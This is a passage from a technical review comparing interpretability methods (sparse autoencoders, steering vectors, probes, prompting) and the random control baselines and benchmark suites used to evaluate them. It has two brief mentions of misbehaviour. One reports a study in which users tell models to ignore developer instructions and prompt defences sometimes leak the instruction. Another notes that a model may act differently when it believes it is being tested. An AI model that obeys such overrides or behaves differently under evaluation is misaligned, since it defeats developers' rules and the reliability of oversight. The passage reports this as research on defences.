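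The researchers tuned their selection procedure on one layer and seven forums, then also tested it on a second layer and four more forums, so they did not evaluate it only on the settings used for tuning. However, they could not get public SAEs to steer well on another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

They also found cases in which the judge seemed too strict. With a latent tagged "training", the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", meaning muscle growth, and the judge gave the concept 0. The answer would have scored zero overall anyway, because its fluency rating was also 0. A latent for cavalry led to a sentence about a hungry horse, which also got 0 for the concept. A strict judge may favour prompting, because a prompted model has the label in its prompt and is likely to use its exact words. In a small trial, Danish students rated somewhat more generously than GPT-4o-mini,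 but there was no clear evidence of bias.

### How much depends on tuning

AxBench's weakest result came from a supervised steering vector, not the SAE. It learns one direction from the responses that contain the concept, and it averaged only 0.026. A few months later, some of the same researchers returned to this method in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They again trained a single added vector to make those responses likely, and it averaged 0.65 on the same four sets of concepts.

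Two changes probably account for most of the difference. AxBench had tuned its dictionary methods, which give each concept one direction, for detection instead of steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues tuned for steering, with 72 runs for every combination of method and training objective. They also varied the steering strength at random during training, so the vector had to work at several strengths, and they report that this made training much more stable. A method can thus move from last place to above LoRA's published score without any change in how it intervenes on the model.

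Their new objective, RePS, rewards the steered model for preferring the response with the concept to the one without it, and rewards the opposite preference when the intervention removes the concept. It raised the single vector's average to 0.72. On the 2B model, the best methods trained this way beat AxBench's prompting score at both layers, 0.798 to 0.698 and 0.805 to 0.731. On larger models prompting kept its lead:

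| Model | Prompting | Single vector trained with RePS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 |

The Gemma 3 rows use fewer concepts and allow much longer answers, so they are not comparable with the first row, but each row uses the same test for both methods.

A trained vector and an SAE latent can both steer a model by adding a multiple of one direction at one layer. If the trained vector scores 0.65 or more, the form of the intervention cannot explain the SAE's score of 0.165. Either the SAE's directions are worse for steering, or the labels point to the wrong ones. An SAE still offers directions for concepts that nobody has thought to specify, which AxBench does not test.

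### Damage that three ratings miss

AxBench's ratings cover relevance and fluency but not whether the model can still do mathematics or refuse a harmful request. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on AxBench's concepts using 15 measures, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. They retrained the methods on new examples and plotted the concept rating against the average damage as steering strength increased.

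One method, A-PSR, beat prompting on AxBench's own score. It applies a learned direction at every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. But it also did more damage than prompting, as did every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did. Yang and colleagues gave the steering methods a small advantage by choosing strengths on the same data they used for scoring.

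The figures below are changes from the unsteered model on the 0-to-2 scale, for English requests to Gemma 2 2B. The last column gives the share of the improvement in AxBench's score that remains when requests are in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Share kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
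| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

How well LoRA compares with prompting depends on the prompt. LoRA looks better than the fixed template, with a larger gain in concept for the same loss of relevance. Compared with the prompt written by a language model, as prompts were in AxBench, LoRA expresses the concept slightly more strongly but is less relevant. Testing a steering method only against a template such as "mention apple trees" therefore means using a weaker baseline than is easily available. However, a comparison with a carefully written prompt credits prompting with some of the skill of the outside model that wrote it.

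Yang and colleagues exclude from this comparison all methods that improved AxBench's score by less than 0.1, including both of their SAE methods. This result does not test the replies to AxBench, because they chose latents by label or detection score rather than by output score. They also used one steering strength for all concepts, so Jørgensen and Hansen's complaint about AxBench applies more to this study than to AxBench itself.

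The ranking may also depend on the amount of training data. On the 9B model, difference-in-means kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few examples, while LoRA, ReFT-r1 and A-PSR needed more of the 144 examples to approach their full scores. Few-shot fine-tuning is a strong baseline at AxBench's budget, but a comparison at five or ten examples could produce a different ranking. Difference-in-means may still score lower than the other methods there, because its full effect is small.

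### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that the prompt baseline "can seem unfair", because developers trained the model to follow instructions. But the model never learned to write sensibly while someone adds a vector to its activations. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as a kind of controlled damage.

Someone choosing a method should still consider prompting, even though it benefits from the model's instruction training. That training is already done, and everyone who uses the model benefits from it. Steering relies on it too, since the steered model must still understand and answer the request. If an engineer wants a chatbot to mention apple trees, and a sentence in the prompt achieves this with less damage than steering, she should use the prompt.

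The objection has more force when the question is scientific. A researcher may steer with a latent to check that it does what its label says. A prompt can't test this, because getting a model to write about China on request provides no evidence about any particular latent. Jørgensen and Hansen see checking labels as the main remaining use of their method, since a label confirmed by steering is less likely to be an accident of the texts used to find it. The relevant baselines for a claim about what a latent does are other directions of the same size added at the same layer, and the claim is not refuted if a prompt steers the model better.

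Prompting is also a weak baseline when prompts are unusable or unreliable. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may continue an instruction as text instead of following it. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which prompting lacks. Yang and colleagues consider this steering's main remaining advantage, because it lets a user push a concept further than a prompt does and accept the resulting damage. A model can also treat a prompt's claim as false. Telling a model that it is not in a test could make it more likely to act as if it is in one, which is a reason to subtract a direction for evaluation awareness instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

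The best measurements concern users who try to override the developer's instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared how well prompts and trained vectors keep a concept out of a model's answers. When users only asked for the concept, the prompt worked better on every model, scoring 1.258 against the vector's 1.031 on Gemma 3 27B, for example. The researchers then chose 20 simple rules and had users tell the model to ignore its instructions. A prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.427 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.275 on the 27B model, while the vector scored 0.870 and 0.734. The prompt failed more often on larger models, and the researchers attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

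Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested a stronger prompt baseline, which repeated the developer's instruction after the user's message. When the attack was a long series of examples that broke the rule, this protected the 12B model about as well as the vector did, although the model then sometimes revealed the instruction. Under the direct attack, it did worse than the vector on all four models. The vectors were trained on examples of each rule, so the measured advantage applies to steering with labelled data. They did not test whether an SAE latent would withstand the same attacks.

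## Control experiments with random and trivial substitutes

Comparing an interpretability method with a prompt or a linear probe shows whether the method is worth using, but not where its score comes from. To find out, researchers replace the part that is supposed to provide the insight (the labels, the SAE's directions or the model's trained weights) with something random or trivial, then repeat the test. If the method keeps most of its score, that part contributed little to it. Examples of such substitutes are AxBench's word-counting classifier and, in tests of whether a method can extract a planted secret, a base model without the secret.

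*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance findings. In the paper's own example, a simple probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. The model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the review.

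### Random labels

A flexible probe may do well because it has learned the task itself, and not because the representation makes the answer easy to read. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they give each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keep that tag in every sentence. "Dog" might be an adverb everywhere. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

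| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Low selectivity doesn't show that the grammar is missing, since all three probes use the same activations. The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

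Selectivity matters for claims about what a model represents. An engineer who only wants a working monitor can ignore it, because a monitor that memorises words does no harm if it still works on new data.

Selectivity is based on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this with a method in which the model itself produces the tag after a learned prompt. The method scored 74% on random tags, about 20 points lower than on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Some of the ability to learn random tags may therefore come from the model under study.

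Random labels also have to preserve the shortcut that researchers want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning, copied into another run, will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other, so they must use information besides position.

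### Random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies used the weights from before training. Others replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

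A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then used it to predict whether the tokens marked in a text were those where the latent was active. On the largest model studied, the AUROC for this task was similar for trained and random weights. In a further control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the AUROC fell almost to chance. The AUROC can therefore show whether latents respond consistently to text, but not whether the model under study has learned anything from text.

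Defenders of SAEs mostly accepted the result and blamed the score. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant quotes Leo Gao, an SAE researcher, who "would strongly bet" that latents from random networks are qualitatively much worse. Another points out that SAEs on random models still learn latents for single tokens, which are the easiest to describe. Anthropic ran this control on a one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token latents, such as one for "file", but could not make sense of most of the others. It concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

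Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. The researchers calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. A latent that is active only on "file" has zero entropy, while one that is equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. The researchers first titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to place the fault with the metrics.

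A tie with a random control thus shows that the score doesn't measure what the model or the SAE learned, but not that they learned nothing, because two sets of latents can be equally easy to describe and still detect different things. Anyone who claims that an SAE found learned concepts needs a score on which the random version does worse.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that descriptions of latents from a random GPT-2 could score highly, but those latents did not reappear when the SAE was retrained with a different random seed. But reproducibility needs its own control. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, in runs with little compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between SAEs was within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

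*SAE-Audit* (2026) compared SAE latents with single neurons and random directions. One of its scores failed to separate the three, because neurons and random directions are active on almost any text. Another useful check was to score each latent, neuron, or direction on passages written for a different feature's name. The neurons and random directions still got 36–66%, while the SAE latents got only 2–4%.

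### Random parts in a trained SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the trained language model and randomise parts of the SAE. They begin with synthetic data whose true directions are known. Each vector has 100 entries and is a sum of about 20 of the 3,200 directions, and the SAE has one latent available for each direction. A direction counts as recovered if some latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

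Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth, TopK, did much better. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data well without finding the true components.

The 9% figure counts rare and common directions equally, but the directions differed greatly in frequency, and the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the common ones. Given the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 9% account for about 60% of all appearances. The SAEs therefore missed nearly all the rare directions but perhaps less than half of what occurred in a typical vector. Unequal frequency isn't the whole explanation, because when every direction was equally common, two of the designs each recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions and still explained 67% of the variance.

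On real activations there is no list of true directions, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- The frozen decoder keeps random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use each one.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start.
- The frozen encoder fixes at random which activations excite each latent, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

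They tested these on reconstruction, on how well descriptions predict a latent's activity, on probing with the best one or five latents, and on causal editing. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at keeping the others unchanged. The figures below are for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

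| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baselines' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matches the trained SAE on both. Across two SAE designs and three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and editing, even with only three random seeds per version. Some of those comparisons used the weaker of two methods for choosing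 the random starting values, but "match" still overstates how well the baselines did overall.

The baselines also differ in how much they randomise. Probing uses only the latents' activity, which the encoder determines, so freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn what probing needs. Freezing the encoder is the better control for probing, and it lowers performance more. The frozen encoder also does worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Even so, it scores 0.64 in one-latent probing, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to dictionary size, since among more than 70,000 latents a few will correlate with almost any concept.

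The soft-frozen decoder can learn a great deal, so its success in editing is weak evidence about random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature will almost certainly not have a similarity of 0.8 or more with any random starting direction. But a unit vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 lowered the decoder's editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

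The editing score also has a high floor, because an intervention that changes nothing gets 0 for the chosen fact and 1 for the others, which averages 0.5. At layer 12, the frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over doing nothing. At layer 19, and in Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-ties there mainly reflect that hardly any edits worked.

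Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each score.

### Deleting words instead of latents

The substitute can also be a simple rule. Marks and his co-workers tested SHIFT on short biographies of nurses and professors. In the training set, gender predicted profession perfectly, so a classifier could succeed by learning either one. The test set broke this link. SHIFT works in four steps:

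1. Find the SAE latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the biased data.
2. Have a person inspect them and judge which are irrelevant to the task, here those related to gender.
3. Switch those latents off.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* repeats the experiment on Pythia 70M and compares SHIFT with deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training biographies. The last column gives each classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

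| Classifier | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no correction | 63% | – |
| Balanced data | 93% | – |
| SHIFT, 55 latents off | 88.5% | 76% |
| SHIFT, only the 10 latents at the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | – |

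The embedding layer comes before the model combines information from different tokens, so its latents can respond only to single tokens. Switching off ten of them achieved most of SHIFT's improvement, which suggests that SHIFT's effect was largely the same as deleting gendered words. A classifier that used only the averaged embeddings of a different model reached 92.7% after word deletion, so the task hardly needs a language model.

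The tie depends on the layer. SHIFT's classifier read layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5%. A practitioner could use layer 1 instead, but someone with only biased data would have no balanced examples for choosing between the two layers.

Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and that the result lowers his confidence in SHIFT on harder ones. He has also raised the possibility that SHIFT works only where word deletion would. But he maintains that SHIFT is impressive because it can remove a known gender cue without labelled data that separate gender from profession, not because it helps find the cue. The only other kind of technique he knows of that can do this is concept bottleneck networks, which base their predictions on named concepts. He expects most of interpretability's value to come from cases like this, where the problem is already known, and only about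 35% from finding problems nobody anticipated.

Word deletion doesn't need such labels either, so on the biographies it meets Marks's condition just as SHIFT does. His argument applies to concepts that no list of words can capture, such as whether a model tells people what it believes is correct or what they believe is correct. If the two agree throughout the available data, deleting words won't separate them. The biographies offer little evidence that SHIFT would work on such concepts, since its accuracy on the worst group was only 58.5% without the embedding latents.

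The post that introduced the word-deletion baseline proposes tests closer to Marks's example, such as removing a reward model's preference for flattery or improving a classifier that detects deception. Studies after SHIFT had applied similar methods to more complex data with promising results, but the post reports no attempt to use them to separate safety-relevant concepts.

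## Benchmark suites that compare sparse autoencoders with each other

A within-family comparison, which ranks SAEs only against each other, helps researchers who design SAEs find the best one. It can't show whether any SAE is worth using for a task, because even the best SAE can perform worse than a simple probe. Someone choosing a method for a task needs an external comparison, which measures SAEs on the same scale as other methods, such as a linear probe or the model's own neurons (here, single entries of an activation vector).

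Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, which has become the standard suite for SAEs. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and scored them in eight ways.

| Score | What it measures | Outside reference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation | The intact model, and the model with the activation set to zero |
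| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts which texts activate a latent | Neurons and raw activations, for one set of public SAEs |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that uses 1, 2 or 5 latents | The same number of raw activation entries |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept misses some of its cases | None, though a probe defines the concept |
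| Unlearning | Removal of dangerous biology knowledge without other damage | None |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removal of an unwanted cue from a classifier | A probe trained on the wanted concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | None |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact without changing related ones | A supervised method, which scores 0.87 |

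Every chart also shows principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, treated as latents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several tasks. They kept those tasks for breadth and describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic rather than practical.

### How SAEBench scores probing, concept removal and unlearning

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as recognising a profession from a biography or a programming language from code. The suite averages each latent's activation over the text, then chooses latents by the same rule as Kantamneni and colleagues. For every SAE, probes on the chosen latents clearly beat probes on the same number of raw activation entries, which reached 65% accuracy. This shows only that latents concentrate a concept in fewer units than raw activations do. In a separate experiment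 on Pythia 1B, a probe on the raw activations reached 94%.

SCR automates SHIFT on biased data such as the biographies of nurses and professors, with a probe instead of a person choosing which latents to switch off. It measures accuracy on balanced data, and the score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on the wanted concept − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74 and the ideal probe reaches 0.95, the score is 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4. The ideal probe provides an upper reference point, but the suite does not include the baseline of deleting gendered words, which did about as well as SHIFT on similar biographies.

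SCR also ranks SAEs unreliably. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested it on artificial activations with known features, where an ideal SAE can be built by hand. With ten latents removed, SCR ranked this ideal SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores both fell as SAEs received more training. The paper recommends against using either metric.

For unlearning, the suite selects latents that are often active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. It tests the same 16 combinations of settings on every SAE. Each SAE's score is the model's lowest accuracy on dangerous biology questions among the combinations that preserve over 99% accuracy on unrelated questions the model could already answer. The ranking of SAEs is reasonably fair because they all get the same search, but a method from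 outside the suite would need a similar one, and the suite includes no fine-tuning method for removing knowledge.

### Better reconstruction, worse latents

Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve the other scores. The clearest case was the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct each activation several times, using progressively larger parts of its dictionary. This training favors general concepts in the first part. At the usual levels of sparsity, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations worse than two leading designs but came first on five of the eight scores.

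Absorption helps explain how an SAE can improve on sparsity or reconstruction while becoming less useful. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept needs two active latents for a text about pigs. It can use only one if it instead learns "pig" and "mammal except pig". This makes the SAE sparser without losing information, but someone who relies on the mammal latent will miss the texts about pigs. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but worsened absorption in most designs.

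Two of the Matryoshka SAE's five wins came from SCR and TPP, so those two are weak evidence. But *SynthSAEBench* found the same pattern on artificial data, where Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction. It also found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, improved reconstruction by exploiting chance overlaps between features without learning the features themselves.

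### One improvement, four reports

Suppose a new design raises one-latent probing accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80. On the same tasks, the best single neuron scores 0.65 and a dense linear probe scores 0.94. Researchers could describe this in several ways:

| Comparison | What the report would say |
|---|---|
| Old SAE | Accuracy rose by 10 points, and errors fell by a third |
| Single neuron | The SAE's lead tripled, from 0.05 to 0.15 |
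| Dense probe | The gap shrank from 0.24 to 0.14, but the new SAE still makes over three times as many errors |
| Choice of classifier | Someone with labels should use the dense probe, as before |

All of these are accurate. If the dense probe had scored 0.78, the new SAE would have beaten it, but the comparison with the old SAE would be the same. The improvement is also unlikely to be noise, because the reliability audit found that the smallest trustworthy difference on one-latent probing is about 0.035 for a single run of each SAE.

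Comparing 0.94 with 0.80 is not a fair test of the SAE as a classifier, because the dense probe can use every entry of the activation vector while the SAE is limited to one latent. A fair test would let the SAE probe use as many latents as work best. The one-latent score is more relevant to someone who wants a single unit to inspect. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports results for both a linear probe and single latents in a model of particle-detector data. The probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for that property.

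### Suites that include other methods

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested how well different methods can change one fact in a model without affecting others. Given the words "Paris is in the continent of", they replace part of the activation for Paris with the corresponding part for Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia", but it should still answer "French" when asked what people in Paris speak. The score averages the two kinds of success, as in the causal-editing test of partly random SAEs. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, as percentages:

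| Method | How it chooses what to replace | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Replaces everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | A classifier trained on labels picks components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | A classifier trained on labels picks latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | Labels determine the directions | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons | A mask trained on edits picks neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
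| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Training on edits finds the directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | As DAS, with training to preserve other facts | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Leaving the model unedited would again score about 50, so the SAE did slightly worse than no edit. One likely reason, which Huang and colleagues point out, is that editing through an SAE also introduces its reconstruction error, a problem the other methods don't have. The SAE also scored lower than neurons, but that result is harder to interpret because the mask that chose neurons was trained on examples of successful edits and the classifier that chose latents was not.

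*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), removed this difference by using the same kind of trained mask to choose neurons, principal components and SAE latents. Its test starts from a hypothesis about a step in the model's reasoning. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might store the carried 1 in one part of an activation. If researchers replace that part with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted answer.

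The figures below are percentages for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Continent of a city | Answer to a simple multiple-choice question | Position of the answer in a science question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 95 (97) | 76 (88) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 84 (99) | 63 (80) |
| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 73 (90) | 54 (70) |
| Principal components | 63 (70) | 57 (96) | 64 (81) |
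| Whole activation | 48 (62) | 61 (100) | 43 (74) |

The benchmark includes 16 comparisons between SAE latents and neurons across all tasks and models, and the latents had the lower average in every one. At the best layer, the latents won three comparisons, each by one point. One of those wins was on an addition task, where Mueller and colleagues consider the results no better than chance. The latents did better against principal components, with ten wins, five losses and a tie. The researchers used public SAEs and did not tune any method exhaustively, so a better SAE might score higher.

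SAE latents beat neurons in SAEBench at sparse probing and automated interpretability. This advantage probably depends on how many units a test allows. If a person can read only one unit, a latent is usually more informative than a neuron. A trained mask over neurons can combine many of them, so it gains less from having the concept concentrated in a few units, and it keeps the information that an SAE loses. SAE latents therefore look more useful for a person inspecting a model than for an automated method that edits a known concept.

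### Dictionaries built with supervision

DAS learns from examples of the edits it has to make, so an SAE can perform worse than it and still be useful. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a "skyline", which shows how much is achievable with supervision. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a skyline that resembles an SAE more closely.

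They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. For each value of each attribute, Makelov and colleagues computed a vector:

*u*(other name = Mary) = mean(*h* | other name = Mary) − mean(*h*)

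The overall mean plus three such vectors approximates any activation in the task. Researchers change Mary to Alice by subtracting Mary's vector and adding Alice's. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as it would with the activation from a sentence that contains Alice.

An SAE might split "Mary" over several latents, so requiring it to have the same three-part structure would be unfair. Makelov and colleagues instead allowed each edit to remove and add any latents, up to two in total. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this measurement, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and positions could appear to control each attribute separately when its edits were actually replacing everything at once.

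SAEs of the original design were markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, but two newer designs were competitive, especially TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents. An SAE with random, frozen decoder directions did much worse, so the trained directions contributed to the result. These results are better evidence for SAEs than MIB's, but the SAEs had two advantages. First, the successful SAEs were trained on sentences of this one type, and SAEs of the original design did worse when trained on ordinary web text. Second, in the most favourable test, the procedure chose latents separately for each edit by comparing the result with the correct activation. Someone making a new edit would not have that activation.

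### The case for comparing SAEs only with SAEs

Comparing SAEs with each other can help a designer decide whether to change the sparsity penalty or enlarge the dictionary, if everything else stays the same. A high score from a dense probe doesn't help with that choice. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, and they advise testing each design at several levels of sparsity because many scores depend strongly on it. Training compute is equal only between SAEs of similar size, since a larger dictionary needs more compute for the same amount of text.

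Some claims need only a comparison between SAEs. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune an existing SAE so that it reconstructs activations better. To check that fine-tuning did not damage the latents, the paper compares probes on all the latents, which scored 93.69% before fine-tuning and 93.71% after. The paper claims no gain in interpretability, and the score of a raw-activation probe would not change its conclusion.

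Using these suites to guide development requires scores that can detect small improvements. The reliability audit compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On one-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a designer who tests each variant with only one seed may choose one because of random variation. Rankings from different measures broadly agreed when the designs differed greatly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 among the similar variants.

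### What later suites added

The most reliable task-related score in the audit was a newer version of sparse probing, which SAEBench added after publication and which is based on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. *SynthSAEBench*, which represents 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, is a minimum test, because an SAE that fails on data built to suit SAEs is unlikely to work on a real model. The benchmark also provides an external baseline of logistic regressions, which beat every SAE.

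Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead ask whether an SAE's latents form a good vocabulary for explanations. Their five criteria are that the latents should cover all the relevant concepts, each represent one concept, not duplicate each other, all be in use, and be active only a few at a time. Across hundreds of SAEs, they found that the latents responsible for most of the activity were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A plain average over latents hides this because it counts every latent equally, however little of the activity it accounts for. These criteria can help researchers choose between SAEs, but they can't be used to compare an SAE with a prompt or a fine-tuned model, which has no latents to score.

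MIB is more open to competing methods because anyone can submit one for testing on hidden data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using non-linear transformations of the activations brought substantial improvements in locating concepts. SAEBench could easily add an external baseline for sparse probing because it already has the activations and labels needed to train a dense probe.

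## Cost accounting: one-off training against task-by-task training

Rankings of SAEs, and most comparisons of SAEs with probes, start from already-trained SAEs. Training an SAE can take far more compute than any single task, so a fair comparison of compute depends on how many tasks use the same SAE.

Let *S* be the one-off cost of training an SAE and labelling its latents, *u* the cost of using it for one more task, and *c* the cost of doing a task with a task-specific method such as a probe. After *n* tasks the SAE has cost *S* + *nu* and the other method *nc*. These are equal when

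*n* = *S* / (*c* − *u*)

Each task saves *c* − *u*, and the SAE breaks even once the savings add up to *S*. If *c* ≤ *u*, it never breaks even. The formula assumes that both methods do the task equally well.

### What training costs

| Collection | Models | Size | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, up to 27B | Over 2,000 SAEs, counting every level of sparsity | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; about 20 pebibytes of stored activations |
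| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs | One A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Over 1 trillion parameters | About 110 petabytes of stored data |
| DLM-Scope (2026) | Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 36 SAEs per model | 150 million tokens; one to six GPUs |

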